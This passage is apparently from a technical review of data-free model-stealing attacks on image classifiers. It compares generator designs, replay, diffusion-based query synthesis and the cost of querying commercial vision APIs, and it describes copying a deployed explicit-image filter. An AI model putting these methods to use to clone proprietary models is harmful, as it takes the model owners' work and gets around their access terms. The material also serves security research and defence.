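The clearest evidence that the class-diversity loss works comes from DFMS-HL, the attack in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. The attack uses hard labels, which make class imbalance especially harmful because a label of "frog" doesn't show how much the image resembles a deer. It starts with a generator trained only to imitate computer-drawn shapes. A CIFAR-10 victim put very few of this generator's images into classes 1, 4 and 6 (automobiles, deer and frogs in the usual numbering). Further training without the loss left the distribution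 skewed, while training with it made the distribution nearly even. The loss raised the substitute's accuracy by about 6 points.

The weight of the loss hardly mattered in a related test, where accuracy stayed between 69.1% and 69.7% as the weight rose from 100 to 1,000. The starting images also affected the balance between classes, as the victim spread grey shapes more evenly than coloured ones. A first substitute trained with grey shapes reached 44.6% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for coloured shapes, but the difference was only about a point after the full attack. The more even balance may also explain why DisGUIDE did better with hard labels when it turned some of its images grey.

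Balancing the classes did not prevent collapse, however. DFMS-HL also trains a discriminator, which keeps the generated images similar to the drawn shapes. When the researchers stopped updating the discriminator but kept the class-diversity loss, the images soon degenerated and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1%.

### Is diversity enough?

Liu and colleagues proposed that diversity is the main reason these attacks work. They queried a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.0% accuracy using images from six sources, and compared the entropy of the victim's predictions with the accuracy of the copy. One source was a generator they had trained with the class-diversity loss alone.

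| Source of the queries | Entropy | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Generator with diversity loss only | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Accuracy broadly rises with entropy, although noise and SVHN are out of order. The generator is the most informative case because its images look nothing like photographs, yet they worked as well as CIFAR-100. But six sources are a small sample, and the accuracies depend heavily on how the substitute is trained. Truong and colleagues had obtained 66.6% with SVHN and only 10.0% with noise.

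In the same experiments, DFME reached 86.9% and DFMS-SL, the soft-label version of DFMS-HL, reached 89.6%. A generator can thus be competitive without being trained to find disagreement. But the comparison favours the diversity loss, which needs no queries to train the generator. DFMS-SL used all 20 million queries to train the substitute on new images, whereas DFME used about 5.7 million of its 20 million to train its generator.

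Other results from the same study show that diversity alone cannot explain the gains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DFME does well even though its images have comparatively low entropy, and they attribute its performance to harder queries. The substitute's loss also matters. Replacing the $\ell_1$ distance with KL in the substitute's training, while leaving the generator's objective unchanged, lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 75.8%.

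They also tried two other versions of the diversity loss. One computes the entropy of each prediction separately and then averages, which rewards images with uncertain predictions and ignores how many classes the batch covers. The other counts how many images the substitute assigns to each class. This count does not change when an image changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient, and the generator would not learn from it unless the code uses some approximation. The original loss did best, but all three gave good copies.

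If the attack works with a loss that ignores coverage, and also with one that may not train the generator, much of its success probably comes from something other than the loss. The generator's architecture is a likely source. When Liu and colleagues removed its convolutional layers, which make neighbouring pixels similar, the attack did no better than random noise. An untrained convolutional generator would be a useful control, but they do not report one.

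The result also seems to conflict with the degenerate images that DFMS-HL produced without its discriminator. That attack used hard labels, a smaller query budget and older types of network, any of which could explain why the diversity loss was not enough there.

The diversity loss scored higher than DFME and DFMS-SL when the victim's training data was mildly unbalanced, even though the loss always aims for even coverage. On a version of CIFAR-10 with between 3,200 and 5,000 images per class, it gave 78.3%, compared with 77.6% for DFME and 76.6% for DFMS-SL. The test does not show what would happen with a very rare class.

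### Forgetting and experience replay

Each training step adjusts the substitute's parameters to fit the current batch, and nothing preserves the fit to earlier ones. This does little harm if every batch comes from the same distribution. But in a data-free attack, every generator update shifts the distribution, so the substitute may forget one kind of image while it learns another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

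When Nguyen and colleagues ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the substitute's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. Someone with test images could save the substitute regularly and keep the best version, but a data-free attacker has none, so the quality of the copy depends on when the query budget happens to run out.

Forgetting can also send the generator back to old patterns. If the substitute forgets the stripes in the earlier example, the disagreement on them rises again, and the attacker pays again for answers it has already received.

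Experience replay reduces both problems. The attacker stores every query with the victim's answer and regularly retrains the substitute on a random selection. This takes only computing time, and the stored answers stay correct because the victim does not change. Kariyappa and colleagues ran MAZE with and without replay, and replay improved the substitute's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

Replay does not eliminate forgetting, since the DisGUIDE run that swung between 51.4% and 74.1% already used it, with room for a million stored images. A random selection also keeps any imbalance in the queries. If 90% of the stored images show frogs, about 90% of the replayed ones will too.

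### CaBaGE

In CaBaGE, Rosenthal and colleagues add three components to DisGUIDE to deal with imbalance, collapse and uninformative queries.

- **Balanced replay.** The attacker keeps a separate store for each class, sorted by the victim's answers, and draws equally from all of them. When a store is full, new images tend to replace those that the substitutes already find easy.
- **Several generators.** Eight generators each make an eighth of every batch. If one collapses, the other seven still supply different images. The class-diversity loss covers the whole batch, so if one generator draws too many cats, the others can draw fewer. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they do not assign classes to particular generators.
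- **Selective querying.** The attacker sends the victim only some of the generated images, as described earlier. The selection relies on the substitutes' predicted classes, because the victim has not yet answered.

They added the components one at a time. The table shows some of the results with hard labels and small query budgets, from 25,000 for MNIST to 2 million for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They had also raised the number of replay batches per round from 3 to 12, so the table includes results for DisGUIDE with both settings.

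| Victim | DisGUIDE, 3 replay batches | DisGUIDE, 12 replay batches | With balanced replay | And eight generators | And selective querying (CaBaGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network without convolutions | 11.4% | 11.4% | 48.6% | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| MNIST, AlexNet | 18.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 19.4% | 64.0% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 80.0% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
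| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 28.8% | 28.3% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 32.7% | 34.7% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 11.9% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 18.0% | 15.4% |

The first row looks like an extreme case of class imbalance. DisGUIDE's accuracy was exactly 11.35% in every run, the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the substitute evidently classified every digit as a one. Balanced replay raised its accuracy to 48.6% with the same number of queries.

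That gain must come from the balancing, not from keeping difficult images. The memory holds a million images, or 100,000 per class once the attacker has found all ten classes. The MNIST attack used only 25,000 queries, so the stores never filled up and no image was replaced.

More replay accounts for much of CaBaGE's lead over the original DisGUIDE. For the two AlexNet victims in the table, just going from 3 to 12 replay batches added 56 and 45 points. But in a separate test on the SVHN victim with the VGG-16 architecture, Rosenthal and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they increased replay. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same change raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4%.

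They ran most of the component tests nine times and compared the results with DisGUIDE at 12 replay batches. Across the 13 settings of their main comparison, balanced replay alone improved results by a statistically significant amount in 4, balanced replay with the generators did so in 8, and the full attack did so in 10. The full attack did significantly worse in one setting, SVHN with VGG-16. They conclude that each component helps.

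The evidence is good for the generators but weak for selective querying. Across 17 cases, including four further settings with larger datasets, adding the generators raised average accuracy in 14, whereas adding selective querying raised it in 8 and lowered it in 9. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that selective querying makes the results more consistent. The confidence intervals narrowed in three of the four larger settings, but each interval is based on only three runs.

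CaBaGE also updates its generators three times per round, while DisGUIDE updates its single generator once, so the number of generators may not explain the whole gain. In a separate CIFAR-100 test that held the other settings fixed, eight generators did about 3.5 points better than one, and sixteen did slightly worse than eight.

With larger query budgets, CaBaGE improved most over DisGUIDE on CIFAR-100 with soft labels. After 10 million queries, CaBaGE reached 75.96 ± 0.25%, compared with 69.47 ± 0.88% for DisGUIDE and 77.52% for the victim. On CIFAR-10, where DisGUIDE was already close to the victim, the gain was only 0.3 points. These comparisons use DisGUIDE's published results with 3 replay batches, so part of the difference may again come from extra training.

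### MetaDFME

Replay helps the substitute adjust to a changing generator. Nguyen and colleagues instead try to make the generator change less from round to round. Their attack, MetaDFME, uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new task in a few further steps. Each round counts as a new task because the substitutes have changed since the previous round.

1. The attacker makes a temporary copy of the generator.
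2. The attacker trains the copy for two steps with the same kind of loss as DisGUIDE, combining disagreement between two substitutes with class diversity.
3. The attacker moves the original generator a small part of the way towards the copy.
4. The copy makes the images for the victim, and the substitutes train on these and on stored queries.

With $\theta_G$ for the original generator's parameters and $\hat{\theta}_G$ for the copy's, the third step is

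$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon\,(\hat{\theta}_G - \theta_G)$$

Suppose a parameter is 1.0 in the original and 1.4 in the copy after its two steps. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the original moves to 1.04, and the next copy starts from there. In ordinary training, the next round would start from 1.4. The original thus keeps what the copies from many rounds have in common, while each copy adapts to the current substitutes.

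Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy throughout an attack that used 10 million queries and hard labels. The table gives the average accuracy for each quarter of the query budget, with a 95% confidence interval, and the final accuracy.

| Part of the budget | CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, MetaDFME | CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.9 ± 3.5% | 54.4 ± 5.5% | 12.9 ± 1.7% | 21.8 ± 3.3% |
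| Second quarter | 61.2 ± 2.0% | 76.4 ± 0.5% | 27.4 ± 1.6% | 45.4 ± 0.6% |
| Third quarter | 73.4 ± 0.8% | 81.5 ± 0.3% | 38.2 ± 0.6% | 53.5 ± 0.3% |
| Last quarter | 80.9 ± 0.7% | 83.0 ± 0.4% | 46.5 ± 0.8% | 55.5 ± 0.2% |
| End of the attack | 81.8% | 85.2% | 50.2% | 56.4% |

After the first quarter, MetaDFME's intervals are two to four times narrower than DisGUIDE's. But the intervals describe the average of many measurements, while an attacker who stops at one moment gets a single value. Each quarter had about 49 measurements, so if the intervals were calculated in the usual way, single values in the last quarter on CIFAR-10 typically differed from the average by about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.3 for MetaDFME. Some of the spread comes from steady improvement rather than oscillation, particularly in the first quarter, when both substitutes were learning fast.

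The final accuracies also depend on when training stops. On CIFAR-10, MetaDFME leads by 3.4 points at the end but by 2.0 on average over the last quarter of training. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 6.2 points at the end and by 9.1 on average over the same period.

The same problem affects the test of how many steps the temporary copy should take. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.0% with one step, 85.2% with two and 83.2% with five, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the three accuracy curves hardly differ during the attack. Much of the four-point spread may therefore be chance, and without repeated runs there is little reason to think two steps are best.

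The baselines in these experiments are also weak. DisGUIDE reached 81.8% on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries, compared with a published 87.9% with 8 million. DFME reached 59.1% with 30 million queries and soft labels, compared with a published 88.1% with 20 million. Nguyen and colleagues note that DisGUIDE's code rescales the victim's data to the range from $-1$ to $1$, the same range as the generated images. They omitted this rescaling because an attacker would rarely know the victim's exact input range. That is reasonable, but the resulting mismatch in ranges may have caused some of the oscillation that MetaDFME reduces.

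Nguyen and colleagues did not test MetaDFME against CaBaGE, which reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 with 8 million queries in the easier set-up. An attacker could combine the two approaches by training several generators with meta-learning and balancing the stored queries.

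## Whether informative queries need to look natural

None of the remedies for collapse and forgetting steers the generator towards images that a person would recognise. Kariyappa and colleagues print one MAZE image for each of their four victim models, and none of the four images shows a distinct object against a background. The generator losses of DFME and DisGUIDE do not reward images for resembling photographs either. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* that images from such generators often lack "realistic visual patterns", and that this makes the substitute less accurate on real inputs.

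### Why disagreement leads away from photographs

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so about $10^{7400}$ different images are possible, and almost all of them look like noise. Training determines the victim's outputs on photographs. On other images, its outputs depend partly on chance factors such as its starting weights, so two networks that agree on photographs can easily differ there. For example, the near-identical networks of Jagielski and colleagues agreed much less often on noise than on test images. A generator that searches for disagreement can therefore find far more of it outside photographs, and its loss does not penalise unnatural images.

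Suppose an image had only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ was zero in every photograph. Let the victim's score for some class be $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the substitute's be $2x_1 - x_2$. The two scores are equal on every photograph but differ by $4|x_2|$ on other images, so the generator sets $x_2$ to the limit of the pixel range. Training on those images corrects the substitute's weight for $x_2$ but doesn't change its scores on photographs.

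Agreement on generated images can also hide errors on photographs. A substitute whose score is $x_1 + 4x_2$ matches the victim on every image in which $x_1 = x_2$, because both scores are then $5x_1$. If the generator produces only such images, the disagreement is zero, but on photographs the substitute's score is half the victim's.

Real networks are harder to split in this way. A convolutional network applies the same filters to photographs and to meaningless patterns, so correcting the substitute on patterns also changes its outputs on photographs. The patterns may even contain features that the victim uses to classify photographs. In *Black-Box Ripper*, Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier of ten monkey species with a generator trained only on images of cats and dogs. They searched for an image that the victim would classify as a bald uakari, a monkey with orange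 fur and a red face. The search turned a dog's snout into a red stain, and the victim classified the result as a bald uakari with 99.98% probability, although it did not really resemble a monkey. The paper relates this to earlier evidence that such networks recognise objects mostly by texture.

Looking natural to a person is thus a different property from being informative about the victim. Attackers have tested how closely the two are related by adding an image prior, a constraint that pushes generated images to resemble some reference images.

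### A realism term learned from 100 images

Kariyappa and colleagues added such a prior to MAZE for an attacker who has 100 random images from the victim's training set, roughly 0.2% of it. In this version, MAZE-PD (for "partial data"), the generator's loss has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(V(x), S(x)\big) - \lambda D(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

The first term rewards disagreement, as before. In the second, $D$ is a critic, a third network that scores each image for realism. The attacker trains it to score the 100 real images high and generated ones low. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to one, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap between the scores by multiplying them all. The gap then estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much the generated images would have to change, on average, to become the real ones. With $\lambda =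 10$, raising the critic's score by 0.1 improves the generator's objective as much as raising the disagreement by 1.

The critic belongs to the attacker, so its ten updates per round need no queries. The table gives the number of queries the substitute needed to reach a normalised accuracy of 0.90.

| Victim's task | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12-fold |
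| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | about 2-fold |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3-fold |

These reductions are approximate because Kariyappa and colleagues ran MAZE at only seven query budgets, with none between 20 and 30 million and none between 0.625 and 1.25 million. If they used the same budgets for MAZE-PD, the true reduction for traffic signs could be anywhere from 16-fold to 48-fold. The final copies also improved, to a normalised accuracy of between 0.97 and 1.0.

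The generated images changed visibly. The printed examples resemble a garment, a traffic sign, the number 888 and a car, each with a clear foreground. The substitute never trains on the 100 real images, so the improvement must come through the generator. But 100 real images are not enough by themselves, since an older attack that only makes altered copies of that many reached 25.1% on CIFAR-10.

But the experiment does not isolate realism. The 100 images come from the victim's own training set, so the generator can learn from them what the victim's classes look like, as well as what photographs look like. The critic also supplies exact gradients, which the victim does not, and these might help even if the images stayed unnatural. A test with 100 unrelated photographs would have helped to separate these effects.

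### Drawn shapes and unrelated photographs

DFMS-HL, the hard-label attack from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, doesn't reward its generator for disagreement between the victim and the substitute. One part of the generator's loss rewards images that a discriminator mistakes for reference images, and the other is the class-diversity loss, calculated from the substitute's predictions. The reference images are either proxy data, meaning available photographs that may be unrelated to the victim's task, or pictures that the attacker draws by computer.

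1. The attacker trains the generator and discriminator on the reference images, as in an ordinary GAN.
2. The attacker sends the victim a mixture of generated and reference images and trains a first substitute on the answers.
3. Using this substitute, the attacker trains the generator further with both parts of the loss.
4. The attacker trains a new substitute from scratch on images from the improved generator.
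5. The attacker updates the generator and the substitute in turn until the query budget runs out.

Stages 2 and 4 take 50,000 queries each, and almost all of the budget goes into stage 5.

The drawings consist of triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses in random places on a plain background. A script draws 50,000 of them, blurs them slightly and shrinks them to 32 × 32 pixels. The table shows how the choice of reference images affected the copy of a CIFAR-10 victim that was 95.6% accurate.

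| Reference images | Hard labels, 8 million queries | Soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.83% | not tested |
| Faces (CelebA) | 85.82% | not tested |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | 92.06% | 93.96% |

(The paper's own table for digits and faces names a smaller victim, a ResNet-18, but its figures for digits and shapes match the runs against the ResNet-34 victim used here.)

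Real photographs of house numbers and faces did only about a point better than triangles and circles, and the paper gives no error margins. The ten CIFAR-100 classes, which include plates, roses, castles and keyboards, were no better than shapes with soft labels. Only the 40 classes gave a clear improvement. The discriminator thus gains little from photographs unless they are varied and resemble the victim's training data.

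That resemblance is closer than the class names suggest, because the two CIFAR sets have a common source and their images share framing, colours and the way they were shrunk. The 40 classes cover things such as furniture, flowers, fruit and trees, with no animals or vehicles, so none overlaps with a CIFAR-10 class. An attacker without a dataset this similar should expect results closer to those with faces and house numbers.

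The kind of drawing mattered more than whether the queries were drawings or photographs. Against a ResNet-18 victim, large overlapping shapes gave 80.3%, small ones 56.3%, and a mixture of both 85.9%, although all three are equally unlike photographs. Frank and Davis's good result with abstract shader images is consistent with this, since those images also contain edges, gradients and textures at several scales without depicting anything.

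The prior prevents the generator from drifting into degenerate images, which happened as soon as the researchers stopped updating the discriminator. During a normal run, they saw the drawn shapes merge until the images looked somewhat like an object in front of a background. They take this as a sign that the generator picks up properties of the victim's training data, but their only evidence is sample images.

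Photographs made a much larger difference with a victim that distinguishes more classes. On CIFAR-100, with 10 million hard-label queries and a victim that was 78.5% accurate, the copy reached 43.56% accuracy with shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs. Because the two datasets share a source, and the paper reports no test with faces or house numbers for this victim, it is unclear how much photographs from other sources would have helped.

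### Strange images that work better than shapes

DisGUIDE is the main evidence that a prior is unnecessary. Its generator had no reference images of any kind, but with the same budgets and hard labels, DisGUIDE reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on CIFAR-100, beating DFMS-HL with shapes on both datasets.

This shows that a good search can help more than a weak prior. A prior can still be useful, because DFMS-HL with photographs from the other CIFAR set beat DisGUIDE by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. DFMS-HL also has no way to look for the substitute's mistakes, while DisGUIDE has no way to keep its queries close to photographs.

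MAZE-PD combined a prior with disagreement and improved on disagreement alone. Beetham and colleagues started with DFMS-HL, which already uses a prior, and improved its finished substitute by training it further on disagreements. A natural next experiment would add a discriminator and some unrelated photographs to DisGUIDE and compare the result with the original at equal budgets.

### Searching inside a generator of photographs

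An attacker can start with a generator that already produces photographs and search for useful inputs to it, instead of training a generator during the attack. Bărbălău and colleagues used a GAN trained on borrowed images and kept the GAN unchanged throughout. Their attack makes each training image as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a class at random, draws 30 lists of random numbers, and sends the 30 resulting images to the victim.
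2. The attacker keeps the ten lists whose images bring the victim's probabilities closest to certainty in the chosen class.
3. The attacker makes 20 copies of these lists, adds a little noise to each copy, and queries the victim with the new images.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, stopping early if the victim gives the chosen class a probability of roughly 0.9.
5. The substitute trains on the best image and the victim's soft label for it.

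A full search takes at least 230 queries for one image. Bărbălău and colleagues say they aimed for accuracy and did not try to limit the number of queries.

| Victim | Borrowed images | Images sent directly | Generator without search | Generator with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (82.5%) | 90 CIFAR-100 classes | 74.5% | not given | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (82.5%) | 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 65.7% | not given | 76.5% |
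| CIFAR-10 (82.5%) | 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 46.6% | not given | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (82.5%) | 6 CIFAR-100 classes | 36.4% | not given | 69.9% |
| Monkey species (77.4%) | Faces | 54.7% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Monkey species (77.4%) | Cats and dogs | not given | 65.0% | 71.6% |

When the borrowed photographs covered few classes, sending them directly worked badly, and the search recovered much of the loss. (The slight rise from 40 classes to 10 may come from a change of generator, since the smallest sets used a different type of GAN.) In the experiment with faces, the unsearched images already looked like photographs of people, and they gave 57.3%. Searching for images that the victim confidently classified as monkeys added 12 points, though the generator still could not draw a monkey. So matching the images to what the victim responds to made a large difference, even though they looked about as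 photographic as before.

### Skipping the generator

If ordinary photographs are good queries, the attacker may not need a generator. E3, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, sends the victim photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with a thousand classes. The attacker uses a language model to compare the names of the ImageNet classes with those of the victim's classes, and draws more photographs from classes with similar names.

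With 100,000 soft-label queries, E3 reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with the victims' 95.0% and 77.3%. Choosing photographs by class name was only 0.37 points better than choosing them at random from ImageNet, so most of the accuracy came from the variety of the collection. ImageNet also contains many kinds of dog, bird, ship and truck, which makes it much closer to CIFAR-10 than faces or house numbers are.

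Part of the success comes from how the substitute is trained. Zhu and colleagues divide the logarithm of the victim's probabilities by a large temperature and apply softmax again. This gives exactly the softened labels that an owner would use in distillation, because the constant that separates log-probabilities from logits cancels, as it does in DFME's logit recovery. They found that training on these labels made the substitute learn faster and finish with higher accuracy.

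The E3 paper reports a lead of more than 50 points over DFME, but its own run of DFME reached only 40.6% with 20 million queries. The lead over DFME's published 88.1% is about six points, which is still striking because E3 used a two-hundredth of the queries.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, can draw most everyday objects. An attacker can use it to make photorealistic images of the right subject without searching existing collections.

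Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They generated 200,000 images per dataset and first trained the substitute on these without querying the victim. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 80.6% before the first query. They then had the victim label some of the images. With hard labels, accuracy rose to 81.5% after 5,000 queries and 87.9% after 200,000, compared with roughly 93% for the victim. (Their text also gives 87% for 5,000 queries, but that does not fit their results table or the 84.2% they report for 10,000.)

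DisGUIDE needed 8 million queries for the same 87.9%. With 5,000, it reached 12.6% and DFME 10.5%, but these comparisons are weak evidence about image quality because a DFME round takes 1,792 queries, so the attack ended before completing its third round. The useful comparison is with a substitute that used the same diffusion images but had no earlier training. It reached 47.9% after 5,000 queries, which suggests that natural images are much better than those from a barely trained generator, though most of the 81.5% came from training without the victim.

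Class names are a strong hint, and an attacker may not have them or may not know how to write a good prompt. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealix*, replace the names with one real image per class. Their attack learns the prompt:

1. The attacker uses a network that links images and text to find words that match the real image.
2. Stable Diffusion draws ten images from these words, and the victim labels them.
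3. The attacker scores the prompt by its consistency, the share of the $M$ images that the victim assigns to the intended class $c$:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[V(x_i) = c\big]$$

4. The attacker writes new prompts that match images the victim accepted and avoid features of images it rejected. Combinations that scored well are more likely to contribute to the next round.

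In one case, the real image for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt produced only dogs, with a consistency of 0. With a rejected image as a negative example, the next prompt dropped the dog and reached a consistency of 1. The prompts are mostly strings of unrelated words.

Zhuang and colleagues gave Stealix 500 hard-label queries per class. They compared it with borrowed photographs and with prompts containing the class name, both at the same budget. They also compared it with DFME at 2 million queries per class. EuroSAT contains satellite images of land, PASCAL contains larger photographs of everyday scenes, and DomainNet mixes photographs with sketches and paintings.

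| Victim's task | Victim | Borrowed photographs | Class-name prompts | Stealix | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 98.2% | 40.1% | 51.2% | 65.9% | 11.1% |
| PASCAL | 82.7% | 22.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 24.4% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 23.7% |
| DomainNet (ten classes) | 83.9% | 39.3% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 18.5% |

(For CIFAR-10, the borrowed images were the satellite images. The other victims received CIFAR-10 photographs.)

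The CIFAR-10 row shows again that looking natural is not enough. Class-name prompts and Stealix had similar consistency, so the victim recognised both sets of images about equally well. But the Stealix images were more varied. They scored 0.76 on a measure of how much of the real data's range they cover, compared with 0.40 for the class-name images, and the copy trained on them was 22 points more accurate.

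DFME did badly here partly because the victim returned hard labels and accepted only ordinary image files. On CIFAR-10, Zhuang and colleagues ran DFME in its original setting and got 87.4%, close to the published result. Rounding the pixels to 256 levels lowered this to 76.4%, and hard labels lowered it further to 23.7%. An attack that selects prompts by counting labels avoids both problems because it doesn't need to estimate the victim's gradients.

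### Is a pretrained generator still data-free?

Shi and colleagues call their attack data-free because the attacker holds no real images. However, the attack uses Stable Diffusion, which learned from an enormous number of photographs, and a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produces images that reflect much of what those photographs showed about cats. For a victim that recognises everyday objects, this amounts to having a similar dataset, which a data-free attacker by definition lacks. Zhuang and colleagues' attack is further from the definition because it also starts with a real image of each class. DFMS-HL meets the definition when it uses drawn shapes but not when it uses CIFAR-100 photographs.

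The distinction matters for judging how much the attack takes from the victim, but it matters little to a thief, who can download the generator for free. On CIFAR-10, 80.6 points of the accuracy of Shi and colleagues' copy come from the diffusion model, and only about 7 come from the victim's 200,000 answers. On CIFAR-100, the copy started at 45.5% and reached 60.5% after 150,000 queries. The substitute in DFME or DisGUIDE starts untrained, so its ability to classify photographs comes entirely from the victim's answers.

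A paper that uses a pretrained generator should report the copy's accuracy before the first query, as Shi and colleagues do. Zhuang and colleagues ran a comparable check with DA-Fusion, another method that makes new images from one real image per class. Their copy of the satellite classifier reached 29.9% without the victim's labels and 59.0% with them, so the labels contributed about half of the accuracy on this less familiar subject.

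A pretrained generator also can't supply useful queries for subjects it can't draw. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a public filter for sexually explicit images, which its owner had trained on private data. Prompts containing only the class name failed to produce explicit images, and the resulting copy did no better than guessing. A copy made with their method, Stealix, reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the filter. They expect any attack that relies on a diffusion model to perform worse when the model has learned little about the subject, as with medical images.

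### When natural images are worth having

Dividing the DFMS results by each victim's accuracy makes the benefit of photographs easier to compare across tasks. The photographs come from the 40 CIFAR-100 classes for the CIFAR-10 victim and from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 victim.

| Victim and answers | Queries | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 20 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
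| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 8 million | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 10 million | 0.55 | 0.93 |

Photographs helped most with hard labels and many classes. This may be because a strange image can resemble several classes slightly and none strongly. A hard label reduces these resemblances, all of which a soft label would record, to one rather arbitrary class name. With a hundred classes, a hard label loses more information, and the generator is also less likely to produce images in the narrow regions that separate similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. The comparison between soft and hard labels is confounded, though, because the soft-label runs had two and a half times as many queries.

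Having many classes does not by itself make photographs necessary. CaBaGE, which uses none, reached a normalised accuracy of 0.98 on CIFAR-100 with 10 million soft-label queries. On CIFAR-10, with soft labels and 20 million queries, DisGUIDE reached 94.0%, the same as DFMS with 40 classes of photographs. Unnatural-looking images seem to be good enough when the victim returns full probabilities and the attacker can make millions of queries.

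The strongest argument for natural images is that they require fewer queries. E3 used 100,000 queries to reach about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 that DisGUIDE reached with 20 million. A generator trained from scratch has to spend many queries before its substitutes can guide it, whereas a photograph is a reasonable query from the first round. With a budget of a few thousand queries, photographs or a pretrained generator are clearly better if either covers the victim's subject.

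An attacker most needs a data-free generator when borrowed photographs do poorly, as they did on satellite images, but it is not a reliable fallback there. Zhuang and colleagues ran DFME against the satellite classifier in the setting most favourable to the attack, with soft labels and unrounded pixels, and 20 million queries produced a copy with 19.0% accuracy. The same attack reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. The gap may be partly due to image size, since the satellite images are four times as large, or to a lack of tuning for this task.

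## Query budgets, test practice and victims other than small image classifiers

Whether an attacker can afford 20 million queries depends on what the victim's operator charges. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal and colleagues put the cost at up to $100,000, which implies half a cent per query. They cite Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked models on Amazon's service for that paper, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. At that price, 20 million queries cost $2,000.

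### What the queries cost now

Amazon's current image-recognition service is more expensive. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, labelling an image costs $0.001 for the first million images in a month, $0.0008 for the next 4 million and $0.0006 for the next 30 million. Sending 20 million images in one month would therefore cost $13,200.

Microsoft's Custom Vision service lets customers train and host their own classifiers. Silzer (2022), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, quoted its price as $2 per 1,000 predictions. Microsoft limits the paid version to ten transactions per second, so a large attack takes weeks. The table applies this price to four query budgets from the literature.

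| Queries | Amazon, 2016 price | Rekognition, current price | Custom Vision, 2022 price | Time at ten queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $3 | $30 | $60 | 50 minutes |
| 250,000 | $25 | $250 | $500 | 7 hours |
| 8 million | $800 | $6,000 | $16,000 | 9 days |
| 20 million | $2,000 | $13,200 | $40,000 | 23 days |

The Custom Vision price is what the model's owner pays Microsoft, and an owner who sells access would presumably charge customers more. Amazon's equivalent, Rekognition Custom Labels, costs the owner $4 per hour of use. In one of AWS's examples, it processes about 10,000 images an hour, so 20 million images would cost the owner $8,000.

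For CIFAR-10, these sums are hard to justify. The $2,400 that Shafran and colleagues estimated for human labels would buy about 2.75 million Rekognition queries. DisGUIDE needed 3.13 million queries on average to match DFME's published 88.1%, and 7.01 million to match the 91.2% of DFMS with soft labels. But an attacker whose victim model was trained on expensive medical images might find $13,200 cheap.

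Queries to a victim on the attacker's own device are free, as Truong and colleagues point out, but the attack still takes time. DisGUIDE needed about 11 hours for 8 million queries on a server with graphics processors. A phone that classified 100 images per second would need more than two days to answer 20 million queries, not counting the time to train the substitute. An attacker who can read the model file on the device doesn't need extraction, so free queries mainly help against models that the device keeps encrypted.

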